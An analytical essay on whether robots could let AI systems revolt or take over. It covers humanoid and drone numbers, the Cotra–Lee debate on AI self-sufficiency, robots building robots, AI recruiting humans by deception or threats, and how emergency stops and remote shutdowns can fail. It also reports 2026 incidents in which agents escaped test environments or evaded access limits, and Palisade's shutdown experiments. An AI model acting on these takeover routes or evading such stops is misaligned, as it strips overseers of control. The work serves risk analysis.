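Service robots work outside production lines. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. Nearly half move goods, and most of the rest guide visitors or clean floors. Consumers bought 34.2 million robots, mainly for housework. These figures are one year's sales, not the number of robots in use, and they cover only the 238 suppliers sampled.

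Humanoids are far rarer. Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installations in 2025 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*) and more than 38,000 in the first three quarters of 2026. Together that is about 54,000, or one humanoid for every 150,000 people, whereas in *R.U.R.* the robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one.

| Kind | How it moves | What it can lift | Running time | What it needs from people |
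|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm | Bolted to the floor | A few kilograms to over two tonnes | Unlimited while the mains power lasts | Scheduled replacement of worn parts |
| Professional service robot | Usually on wheels, over flat floors | A tray of food to a loaded rack | Several hours, then a charging dock | New batteries and wheels, and freeing when stuck |
| Humanoid | On legs or wheels | A few kilograms per hand for a small model | About two hours for a Unitree G1 | Repairs to joints and hands, and after falls |
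| Household cleaner | On wheels, on one storey | Almost nothing | An hour or two | Emptying, untangling and new brushes |

The strengths and running times are rough figures based on what manufacturers claim for typical models. The strongest robots in the table cannot move from room to room. A mobile robot has to carry its own battery and motors, which limits how much else it can lift and for how long.

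A robot's weight and speed matter more than a human shape. A 40-kilogram humanoid that walks into somebody at 2 metres a second has about 80 joules of kinetic energy (half its mass times the square of its speed). A 1,500-kilogram car at 30 miles an hour has about 135,000 joules, roughly 1,700 times as much. A humanoid could do far more damage with a knife than with its own weight, but it would have to keep hold of it and stay upright while the person fought back or ran.

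### Why counts of humanoids disagree

The IFR counted about 7,000 humanoid robots for 2025, while Counterpoint counted 16,000. Omdia, another research firm, put the figure at about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026).

Much of the difference comes from how each organisation defines a humanoid. The IFR's figure covers robots taller than 140 centimetres for commercial and professional use. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* adds that the robots must look human and operate autonomously in places designed for people, though they need not have legs. The count leaves out consumer and military models. It also excludes the Unitree G1, one of the best-selling humanoids, because it is only about 130 centimetres tall.

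Robot counts also depend on whether they cover units built, shipped or sold. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, cites Unitree's listing prospectus, which reports that the company built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and sold 5,215. Omdia put Unitree's shipments at 4,200, almost a quarter below the prospectus's figure.

The figures for the first half of 2026 are further apart:

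| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global, a research firm | About 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint | More than 22,000 worldwide |
| A Chinese industry group | More than 40,000 from China alone |

Smart Analytics Global counted 8,400 robots from AgiBot and 5,900 from Unitree, according to GDN Online. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives about 9,700 and more than 7,000 for the same companies. These two differences account for most of the gap between the research firms' totals. The industry group's total is harder to explain. It covers six months but is larger than Counterpoint's total for nine, and Liao notes that the group did not disclose its method.

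Counterpoint's figure of 38,000 is at least consistent with the output reported by AgiBot, the biggest maker. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports the company's statement that it had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September. Omdia's figure for AgiBot in 2025, Counterpoint's for the first half of 2026 and AgiBot's share of the third quarter add up to about 19,500.

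Most of these robots don't work alongside many employees. Counterpoint estimates that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data, with 13% going to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) cites the rival count and reports that over 70% went to industrial and commercial uses. Both could be right if commercial uses include entertainment, such as a robot rented to dance at a shop opening. Carmakers were running pilots with at most a few dozen humanoids per plant, according to the IFR official quoted by Reuters. The largest group that ITHome mentions is at the Chimelong theme parks in China, where AgiBot expected to have about 1,000 by the end of 2026.

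Forecasts vary even more than counts. For 2026, Counterpoint expected over 50,000 humanoids, Smart Analytics Global around 60,000 and Bank of America 90,000. Reaching Bank of America's figure would now require about 52,000 in the fourth quarter, more than three times the third-quarter total. For 2030, Bank of America expects 1.2 million and Smart Analytics Global half a million. The International Federation of Robotics said in May 2026 that humanoids would not become general helpers in factories and homes on a mass scale in the near or medium term.

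### Armed drones and ground robots

Military drones are the robots that kill people in large numbers. In the war in Ukraine, both armies use small drones that carry an explosive into the target, and Ukraine alone has reported making more than a million drones a year. A pilot usually steers the drone using video from its camera, over a radio link or an optical fibre that jamming cannot interrupt. Some models can lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and fly the last stretch themselves if the link fails.

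Ground robots are less common at the front. Armies use them mainly to carry supplies and bring back wounded soldiers. Some carry machine guns, which an operator normally aims and fires from a distance.

Some drones steer themselves over the last stretch to a target that a person has picked, while other weapons also pick the target. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives on it without a further order. Recognising a radar signal is much simpler than telling a soldier from a farmer, so the Harpy's age does not mean that machines have long been able to choose human targets reliably.

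The number of drones that can attack together also depends on who picks the targets. Somebody who steals a thousand drones and has ten helpers can fly only about ten at once if each drone needs a pilot, but he can launch all thousand if the drones choose their own targets. Autonomous target selection therefore matters more to the threat model than another kilogram of explosive.

Small drones can be very destructive, but they can't keep operating for long without people. Most can fly for well under an hour, and one that carries its explosive into a target is destroyed. Soldiers charge the batteries, fit the explosives and launch each drone. A hostile program that controlled every drone in a depot could do terrible damage in an afternoon, but few usable drones would be left by the next morning unless people restocked the depot.

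### Munroe's failed uprising

Randall Munroe, who worked on robots at NASA before he became known for the web comic xkcd, wrote *Robot Apocalypse* in the early 2010s to answer a reader's question. He supposes that every existing machine is reprogrammed to attack people blindly. He therefore assumes that the robots are hostile and act together, and tests only their force and endurance.

In an uprising, doors would stop most robots. Experimental robots would charge across the laboratory, hit the door and fall over. A few would reach the corridor, and people would later find them in the toilets, attacking a paper towel dispenser. Factory arms would be dangerous to anyone within reach, but everyone else could leave. Bomb-disposal robots would be stuck in their storage boxes. Armed drones already in the air would be a real danger until they ran out of fuel and missiles, but those on the ground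 would be trapped in their hangars.

Cars would do more harm. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 100 billion hours of driving, or roughly ten million cars on the road at any moment. Munroe thinks the drivers of these cars would be in serious danger, though they could still steer and pull the parking brake. Parked cars can't detect people, so they would accelerate blindly, and there are more trees and telephone poles to hit than people.

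Munroe makes an exception for nuclear weapons. People have to turn the keys, but they rely on computers for their information, and those computers could give them false information. Some people would refuse a false order and some would obey it. Munroe then separates machines whose only goal is to destroy people from machines whose goal is to replace them. A nuclear explosion gives off an electromagnetic pulse that destroys electronics, and computers tend to be in the same places as people, so machines trying to survive would also be attacking themselves.

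Some of this is out of date. Many cars can now find the road using cameras and software, and Waymo's taxis operate without a driver. Some new cars steer electronically, without the mechanical link that Munroe's drivers relied on. Figure's humanoid robot has worked in 30 homes it had not seen before. Small armed drones, which barely figured in the arsenal Munroe described, are now used as ordinary ammunition.

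Factory arms are still fixed to the floor, and fuel and ammunition still run out.

Munroe's sketch depends heavily on his machines attacking "blindly", meaning all at once, including the ones in boxes and behind closed doors. A person or program that planned the attack would wait until the drones had fuel and the cars were on the road, and would leave out the laboratory robots. Better timing would make the first hour much worse than in Munroe's version, but the machines would still need refueling afterwards.

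### Cotra and Lee on machines without people

A robot population needs power and repairs to last more than a day, and it needs replacements once its parts wear out. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, calls AI "self-sufficient" if it can provide all of this. If a plague killed every human, self-sufficient AI systems and their machines could keep the power stations running, mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips and keep increasing in number.

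In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree about when AI could do without humans. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

#### Hands

Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not very useful yet because their AI is poor. If so, better AI could make the bodies that factories already produce much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are poor as well. Dancing looks hard but is mostly physics that engineers can calculate. Picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, which people judge using the many touch sensors in their hands. Human hands can also move in many directions.

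Clara Collier, who interviewed them, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that there is no good data to train on, because engineers lack the sensors even to record what a hand feels. She also gave the usual reply, that robot hands might make up for this with other kinds of sensor, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for not seeing as people do.

The shirt-folding and table-clearing results suggest that better software lets existing grippers do more. They don't settle the question, because robots running an economy would also have to thread cables through crawl spaces and change worn bearings. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines with bigger knobs. Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which tends to fall as production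 grows.

#### Durability and repair

Lee worries most about wear. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days. A human body, by contrast, works for decades and heals its own cuts. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would not be worth buying, however clever it was.

In a simple model where robots fail at random and nobody repairs them, the share still working after time *t* is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average working life.

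| Average life without repair | Working after a day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 87% | 1.4% | None |
| Six months | 99.5% | 85% | 14% |
| Five years | 99.9% | 98% | 82% |

Every robot in the table could take part in a one-day attack, but only the best could occupy a place for a year without repairs. Charging reduces the force further. A humanoid that walks for two hours and then charges for two is out of action half the time, so keeping 1,000 on patrol requires 2,000 robots and a working electricity supply.

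Lee's evidence that such problems are slow to solve comes from wheeled robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's robots delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he guesses that the reasons are repairs, human labour and thin profits. Waymo took many years to get from handling 99% of situations to being reliable enough to sell rides.

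These are good reasons to expect slow commercial growth, but they are weaker evidence about what is physically possible, because Starship would have grown faster if it had been willing to lose money. A government at war, or an AI system with its own aims, might not need its robots to be profitable. It would still face a similar limit, because a robot that takes more work to maintain than it can do is a burden on any economy.

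#### Scale

Lee expects that making 100 million or a billion humanoids will take 10 to 20 years once a good one exists. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee mostly accepted this, but said that producing robots in large numbers would not by itself make them repairable.

If makers shipped 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled their output every year, the total shipped would pass 100 million in 2036. If output tripled every year, it would do so in 2033. Shipments in 2026 were on course to triple, so Cotra's ten years is arithmetically possible. But most of those robots were used for entertainment and research, and demand for entertainment robots could run out long before the total reached 100 million. Cotra and Lee disagree, in effect, about whether the growth that matters, beyond those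 uses, has started.

Lee also thinks that firms will keep preferring simpler machines. For most jobs, a cheaper, bolted-down robot can do 90% of the work if a person puts the box of parts next to it. This kind of progress could automate 99% of a job and still require a person on site. He therefore treats sales of humanoids as the warning sign to watch. Cotra gives more weight to automation of any kind, and wants someone to map every step that chips and electricity depend on and count the people at each.

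#### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee asks what would happen if everybody in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge that they have not written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong.

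Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on those jobs because a shortage of chips makes it profitable. She adds that more capable systems may be able to learn an unfamiliar job as a newcomer would, by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly and improving. Lee doubts that automating these jobs would save much in wages. He suspects that routine work in chip factories is already automated and that the remaining workers are there to deal with breakdowns.

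Chip-making matters because a robot population that cannot replace its chips has a fixed lifespan, like the robots in *R.U.R.* after Helena burned the instructions for making more. But Collier pointed out that somebody also has to mine the ores and organise the transport, and that firms have less reason to automate a small supplier far up the chain than a chip factory. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots would take over these varied jobs together, much as language models learned to write essays, code and answer history questions from one broad course of training. That may be right, but her forecast then depends on robots handling unfamiliar work, which is what current robots do worst.

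#### When some people remain

Full self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra thinks weaker ones will matter more for policy. For example, an AI population might depend on people without training who wear cameras and earpieces and do physical work as the AIs direct. Lee agrees that this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, although he hopes people would not accept it.

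Cotra and Lee differ on how many people AIs would need to keep running. Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions. She finds it plausible that the number could fall to thousands, with millions of robots doing the rest of the work. Lee thinks it would remain far higher, because the last 1% of the work is scattered across many places. For example, if a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be there.

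To put his point into numbers, suppose that 100,000 mines, power stations, ports and factories each need one person on hand at all times. If each person works 40 hours a week, covering all 168 hours takes 4.2 people per site, or 420,000 altogether. Captors who forced them to work 84 hours a week would still need 200,000. Robots that travelled between sites could reduce this number, but only if the work could wait until they arrived.

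### How fast robots could build robots

If robots can do all the work of making robots, each new robot can help make more. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect this feedback to develop in three stages. AI systems would first direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and the factories could copy themselves about once a year using existing physical technology. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

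The world's stock of industrial robots took somewhat less than seven years to double. Doubling every year would be much faster, though the past rate reflects demand for robots more than how quickly they could be built.

The robot population can grow only if a robot works more hours before it wears out than the robot-hours needed to make another, counting the mining, parts, chips and electricity. Lee's one-week robot, working 12 hours a day, provides 84 hours of labour in its life, so making its successor would have to take less than 84 hours, from ore to finished machine. A robot that lasts five years at the same pace provides about 21,900 hours. If each new robot takes 4,380 hours, one robot can build a copy in a year and have four years of work left to build more, so durability also affects how fast the population grows.

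Building new robots takes furnaces, chip factories and power stations as well as labour, and those take time to build even with unlimited workers. If the number of humanoids doubled every year from today's 54,000 or so, it would take about 11 years to reach 100 million, and the doubling could start only once the robots were good enough to do the work.

Any job that robots can't do limits how many robots can be built. Suppose a robot takes 1,000 hours of labour to make and people must supply 1% of it, or 10 hours. Ten thousand people who each work 2,000 hours a year can then support production of at most 2 million robots a year. If people must supply 10%, the same workforce can support only 200,000. Growth is no longer explosive, because adding robots does not add people. But 2 million robots a year would still make a very large army, so a ruler who controlled the remaining workers would not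 have to wait until the last 1% of the work was automated.

Counterpoint reports that Tesla and Figure plan to use robots on the production lines that build their humanoids. But assembly is only the last of many steps in making a robot, and people do most of the others.

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, the writer Alexey Turchin guesses that a hostile AI in control of a country could build such an economy in about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. He gives no calculation for this estimate. He also thinks the project would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy and would be most vulnerable to attack during construction. Both points count against his timetable, because a project that large would be about as hard to hide as to build.

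### Whether a hostile AI needs robots at all

A hostile AI system might get people to act for it. The philosopher Toby Ord observes in *The Precipice* (2020) that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained their power by using words to persuade millions of others to fight for them, not through their own physical strength.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first AI system with human-level skills could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, because training a system takes much more computing than running it. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. He argues that the copies would have no bodies, but could make money by trading or inventing things, operate machines remotely and recruit human allies through payment, deception or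 threats.

People could still shut down the servers that the AI copies run on. Karnofsky answers that the copies would look for a headquarters. A human ally could rent the building and own the computers, so it would officially be an ordinary business. Its income could pay for more property, and eventually for factories and weapons. Once the headquarters could do enough damage, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack small, well-armed countries.

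Karnofsky's argument assumes that AI systems with human-like abilities coordinate to overthrow humanity, a premise he states openly but doesn't defend in the essay, and it addresses only force. Within those limits, he argues persuasively that an attacker with money and patience doesn't need to own a robot at the start. He is less persuasive on how an attacker with a rented server hall would acquire an army, because he lists possibilities without showing how any of them would get past a competent government.

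If Anyone Builds It's *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, an online supplement to a book about superintelligent AI, gives real cases of language models influencing what people do. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, though the model had not been trying to win supporters. Hundreds of people turned up for a Halloween parade that existed only in a model's output. The supplement also cites crime bosses who have run their businesses from prison. These cases show that software can get people to act, but going to a parade only takes an evening, and someone willing to do that may not be willing to rob a bank or fire on a crowd.

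The supplement also agrees with Cotra that software limits robots more than hardware does. On that view, a sufficiently capable AI could take over existing robots and use them better than their makers had. But those robots would still be limited to about 54,000 humanoids with two-hour batteries and millions of robot arms that can't leave their factories.

Turchin distinguishes three aims that arguments about AI takeover often conflate. An AI could kill everybody without robots if it did not mind perishing too, since people supply the electricity it needs. It could rule without robots by enslaving people. To go on ruling a world without people, it would need machines that could run everything themselves. Cotra says that AI systems would seem to need self-sufficiency to drive humanity extinct, but by Turchin's distinction they would need it only to survive the extinction.

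Rule by enslavement requires guards. Human guards can refuse orders, as soldiers have done in failed coups, or take bribes, or let people go. Robot guards remove that risk but again depend on batteries and repairs. Turchin's own scenario uses humans first and robots later. The AI takes over one country through a human puppet, builds its robots there, and only then attacks the rest of the world.

The number of workers an AI needs therefore affects how many guards it needs. Cotra points out that once a machine economy depends on only a few thousand or a few hundred people, a small group of captives or willing collaborators could keep it going. If an AI needed 20 million workers, it would have to govern something like a country, and the workers would have many opportunities to refuse. It could keep 2,000 workers in a single guarded town, unless Lee is right and half of them have to be at mines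 and power stations on the other side of the world.

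## How robots are stopped, and whether there would be warning

People can cut the power to a robot's motors, limit how fast and how hard it moves, stop charging it, send it a shutdown command, or switch off the distant computers it relies on. The sixth condition for a revolt is that all of these measures fail, or that the robots do harm before anyone tries them.

### Ways to stop a robot

The red emergency-stop button on a factory arm opens an electrical circuit, which cuts power to the motors either immediately or after the arm has braked. This circuit is separate from the software that chooses the arm's movements, so the button works equally well whether the problem is a faulty camera, an intruder's order or a policy with its own aim. In Palisade's shutdown experiments, by contrast, the stop relied on software that the model could change.

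An emergency stop works only if someone near the button realises that something is wrong. Stopping 1,000 robots by hand would take 20 people 25 minutes at 30 seconds per robot, even if they could approach every robot freely.

A safety controller can stop a robot without a person noticing a problem. It is a separate computer that compares the robot's speed, position and force with fixed limits and stops the robot if any reading exceeds its limit. Some controllers also use sensors to detect people. Suppose an arm moves towards a worker at 1 metre a second, the worker walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second, and the system takes half a second to detect the worker and stop the arm. The gap can shrink by as much as 0.5 × (1 + 1.6) = 1.3 metres in that time, so the controller has to act while they are more than 1.3 metres apart.

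These limits apply to a robot's movements, whatever their purpose. A force limit can keep an arm from crushing a hand, but it may not prevent a cut if the arm is holding a knife, because cutting takes little force.

Cutting mains power stops a factory arm at once but leaves a mobile robot running on its battery. In a fleet of humanoids with two-hour batteries and charge levels spread evenly from empty to full, switching off the chargers would stop half the robots within an hour and the rest within two. This could end an occupation, but the robots would have ample time to carry out a massacre first.

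A remote disable command can reach thousands of robots in seconds if they are connected and the part of each robot that receives the command still works. If the command reaches 99% of 10,000 robots, someone has to stop the other 100 in person.

Withdrawing a cloud service stops only robots that depend on it. A robot whose planner runs in a data centre gets no new steps once the service ends, though the policy on board may finish the movement it has started. A robot that carries all its software can continue as before, unless its designers have made it stop when it loses contact. For example, the operator's system can send a permission signal every second, and the robot can be set to stop if five seconds pass without one. But a network failure that lasts that long also stops the robots, including those carrying medicine round a hospital.

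Having several of these methods helps most when they share no parts. If two of them send their signal through the same computer, a fault in that computer disables both.

### Why a legged robot can't simply lose power

A bolted-down robot arm or a four-wheeled cart stays where it is when it loses power, but a two-legged robot can fall, because its motors must keep correcting its balance. ISO's draft standard for such machines defines them partly as robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power".

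A fall can be worse than a collision. If the centre of mass of a 40-kilogram humanoid drops by 60 centimetres, the fall releases about 235 joules (40 × 9.8 × 0.6), about three times the energy of the same robot walking into somebody at 2 metres a second. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) reports that companies using two-legged robots have to bear the risk of injury and damage from falls, and that the lack of safety rules is one of the most frequently mentioned barriers to wider use. European machinery law has long required an emergency stop to end the danger as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. These aims conflict for a two-legged robot, because stopping it quickly can make it fall.

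Designers can have the robot stand still and keep balancing, or kneel before the power goes off. Both require the motors and balance software to work for at least another second or two, and the robot may be unable to kneel on a staircase or while carrying a heavy box. The layered design of many humanoids makes a controlled stop easier. It can cut off the planner and the policy that chooses movements but leave the balance controller on, since that controller has no information about the task. But if the balance controller is itself at fault, or the robot is holding somebody by the throat, letting it fall is probably the lesser harm. A humanoid therefore needs both a controlled stop and a complete power cut, and whoever presses the button needs to know which one it triggers.

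### A stop that reaches every robot

The speed of a remote disable is also its main danger. Anyone who gained the authority to send the command could halt every robot at once, using a feature the owners had installed for safety. If 10,000 humanoids lost power together and one in a hundred was standing beside somebody, about 100 people could have a robot fall on them. Even robots that stopped gently would block warehouses and leave deliveries unfinished.

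The harm an attacker could do through the stop channel depends on what else it carries. If it carries only stop commands, the attacker can do no more harm than stopping the robots would, but if it also carries new instructions or software, he could direct them. Operators can divide a fleet into ten groups with separate keys so that one stolen key affects only a tenth of the robots, though stopping the whole fleet in an emergency then takes ten commands instead of one. Requiring two people to approve the command protects against a rogue employee but delays the stop when robots are already attacking. A false stop may be a greater worry than a missed one for hospital robots, but a missed stop is surely the greater worry for armed robots.

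An enemy could use a military robot's off switch against it. In the Gizmodo interview, Singer gives the example of a robot that reaches Osama bin Laden, who then reaches behind its back and switches it off. A military stop therefore has to accept commands only from its own side. The permission signal that suits a warehouse is also a poor choice for a weapon, since an enemy could stop every weapon in range by jamming the radio.

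Commanders can instead set limits before launch. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main US policy on autonomous weapons, requires them to complete their attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Such a limit can work without a radio link and gives the enemy no stop command to exploit, but it doesn't let a commander call off an attack early after learning that the target is a school.

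The US government also wants to limit suppliers' ability to switch off its AI systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, sets out policy on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), contracts must prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), adds that the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

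A military has good reason to bar manufacturers from disabling the drones it buys, since a company's engineer could otherwise ground them in the middle of a battle. But the same rule would remove a check on a government that turned robots on its own people, because the maker would be one of the few parties outside that government with the technical means to stop them.

### What the rules require

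The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets health and safety requirements for the design of machines sold there. It applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, manufacturers must follow the older Machinery Directive. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, notes in a publication also titled *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that there is no transitional phase in which manufacturers can choose between the two.

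The Regulation has specific requirements for AI-driven machines and autonomous systems because the previous rules did not cover them adequately, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation* by BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. The Regulation also counts software as a possible safety component. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* explains that it makes security part of safety by requiring makers to design in "protection against corruption". Under the old Directive, makers could more easily treat a robot that obeyed strangers as someone else's responsibility.

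The strictest provision requires an outside body to assess six categories of product, according to a summary by the European Parliament. Two of the categories cover machine learning, but only where a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. A humanoid can choose every movement with a neural network and still fall outside both categories if a conventional controller enforces its safety limits. This is reasonable for collisions, because the controller restrains the network whatever it has learned, but the controller does not prevent a harmful task that the robot can carry out within those limits. It is also debatable whether a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale counts as self-evolving.

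Retraining a robot after its sale can bring it back under regulatory scrutiny. The Regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that makes certain new protective measures necessary. If an owner taught a kitchen robot to use a chainsaw, that change might qualify. The manufacturer's planned updates would not, although they reach far more robots.

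The Regulation excludes weapons and machinery specially designed for the military or police. It also excludes household appliances covered by certain other EU product laws, probably including most robot vacuum cleaners.

In February 2025, ISO (2025) published a new edition of ISO 10218-1, its standard for factory arms. It covers safe design, measures to reduce risk and the information that makers have to give users. Part 2 covers installing the arm in a workplace. The standard doesn't apply to robots made before its publication. Judging by the number installed in 2025, those were roughly seven-eighths of the robots in factories that year. The standard deals with the safety of the arm and was not written for learned policies.

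No existing standard fully covers balancing robots on industrial sites. The national standards body BSI explains why in its notice of a proposed new standard, ISO 25785-1. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. An IEEE (2025) report on humanoids found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when still.

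ISO 25785-1 was a working draft in June 2025 and a committee draft a year later, with more rounds of comment and voting to come. It will cover industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It will not cover consumer robots, military robots or robots whose speed and direction a person controls, even if they are humanoids.

The US directive deals with learning systems more directly. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that the 2023 edition added a demand for technology that the relevant staff can understand and audit. He linked this to the spread of deep learning, which had barely begun when the first edition appeared in 2012. The directive also requires:

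- clear procedures for trained operators to switch the weapon's functions on and off
- protection against tampering and against interference by unauthorised parties
- tests that look for "unanticipated emergent behavior"
- evidence, for weapons that go through senior review, that engineers can reprogram them quickly enough to correct behaviour nobody intended

Quick reprogramming is redirectability in the service of safety, so it makes the protection against tampering more important.

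Under US Defense Department policy, most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The exceptions include some defensive systems that a person supervises, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons. CSIS noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the earlier edition never used the phrase "human in the loop". The newer edition calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy doesn't apply to unarmed robots, so it wouldn't cover an army's cargo humanoid unless someone armed it.

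In *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, Harvard Law School's human rights clinic objected that the 2023 edition of the policy had deleted several references to "loss of control". The change may matter less than it seems, because the older text referred to losing control "to unauthorized parties" and the newer one still requires protection against their interference. Neither wording describes a weapon that escapes control without outside interference, though the tests for emergent behaviour could reveal one.

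NSPM-11 required the department to update the directive within 90 days (by early September 2026) and to review it every year after that.

| Rule | Robots it covers | Status | Written with learning systems in mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Most civilian machinery sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Yes, with outside assessment where learning performs a safety function |
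| ISO 10218:2025 | New industrial arms | Published | Not mainly |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Committee draft in mid-2026 | Not mainly, its subject is balance |
| Directive 3000.09 | US weapons with autonomous functions | 2023 edition, update ordered in June 2026 | Yes, in its rules on testing and auditing |

None of the four includes a general requirement that someone be able to stop a whole robot population at once. They regulate the design of a machine or weapon system, whereas the danger of a mass attack comes from the number of robots involved.

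### Singer's argument from surprise

A stop is useful only if someone decides to use it, and Singer thought people would have many chances to do so. He argued that nobody would build a superintelligent robot without first building some that were nearly as intelligent, and that someone would push back at each stage. A revolt would therefore have to overcome people who had already seen several smaller revolts.

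Misbehaviour by weaker robots can serve as a warning only if people can see it, and if those who see it have both the power and a reason to act. The argument that such a warning would come is fairly good for goal divergence, because a fault in training is likely to cause clumsy misbehaviour before a machine can act on it skilfully. The argument is poor for misuse. A general who plans a coup needs robots that obey, and they can behave perfectly for years until he gives the order, so watching them would not reveal the plan.

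### Warnings and responses in 2026

The events of 2026 tested the argument on software agents, which are closely related to the planners in robots. Weaker misbehaviour did come first: OpenAI has said that its teams saw agents taking unexpected actions and breaking out of their test environments as early as May, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. These early signs did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face two months later, in July.

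People did push back afterwards, beginning with the companies. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The company delayed its largest planned training run for longer. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

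OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then, as the Press Trust of India reported, paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

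This is evidence for Singer's view, since two companies that were competing fiercely stopped profitable work, and one withheld a product. But the next incident came only 23 days after the large run restarted, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

Governments did less to slow things down. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as a way for the companies to police themselves.

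The next day his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply robotic and autonomous systems to all the US armed forces (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The department had until October 2027 to prepare for it, only the president could set it up, and its commander would need the Senate's approval (The National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). On 1 October the Army ordered faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and autonomous artillery and missile systems, among other things, by the 2028 financial year. On 30 November the leaders of Project Agincourt, the effort to set up the command, issued a memo with near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

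The Pentagon revised its targeting principles in April, before the summer's incidents, without announcing the change, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the revised document, the Pentagon foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

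The incidents involved software in company tests, so it would be unfair to say that the Pentagon ignored a warning about its own weapons. It also has a strong reason to hurry, since drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. But Singer's argument depends on somebody pushing back at each stage, and competition between armies discourages this. He recognized the problem. When the interview turned to halting such work, he said people could do so if they also stopped war, capitalism and the instinct for invention.

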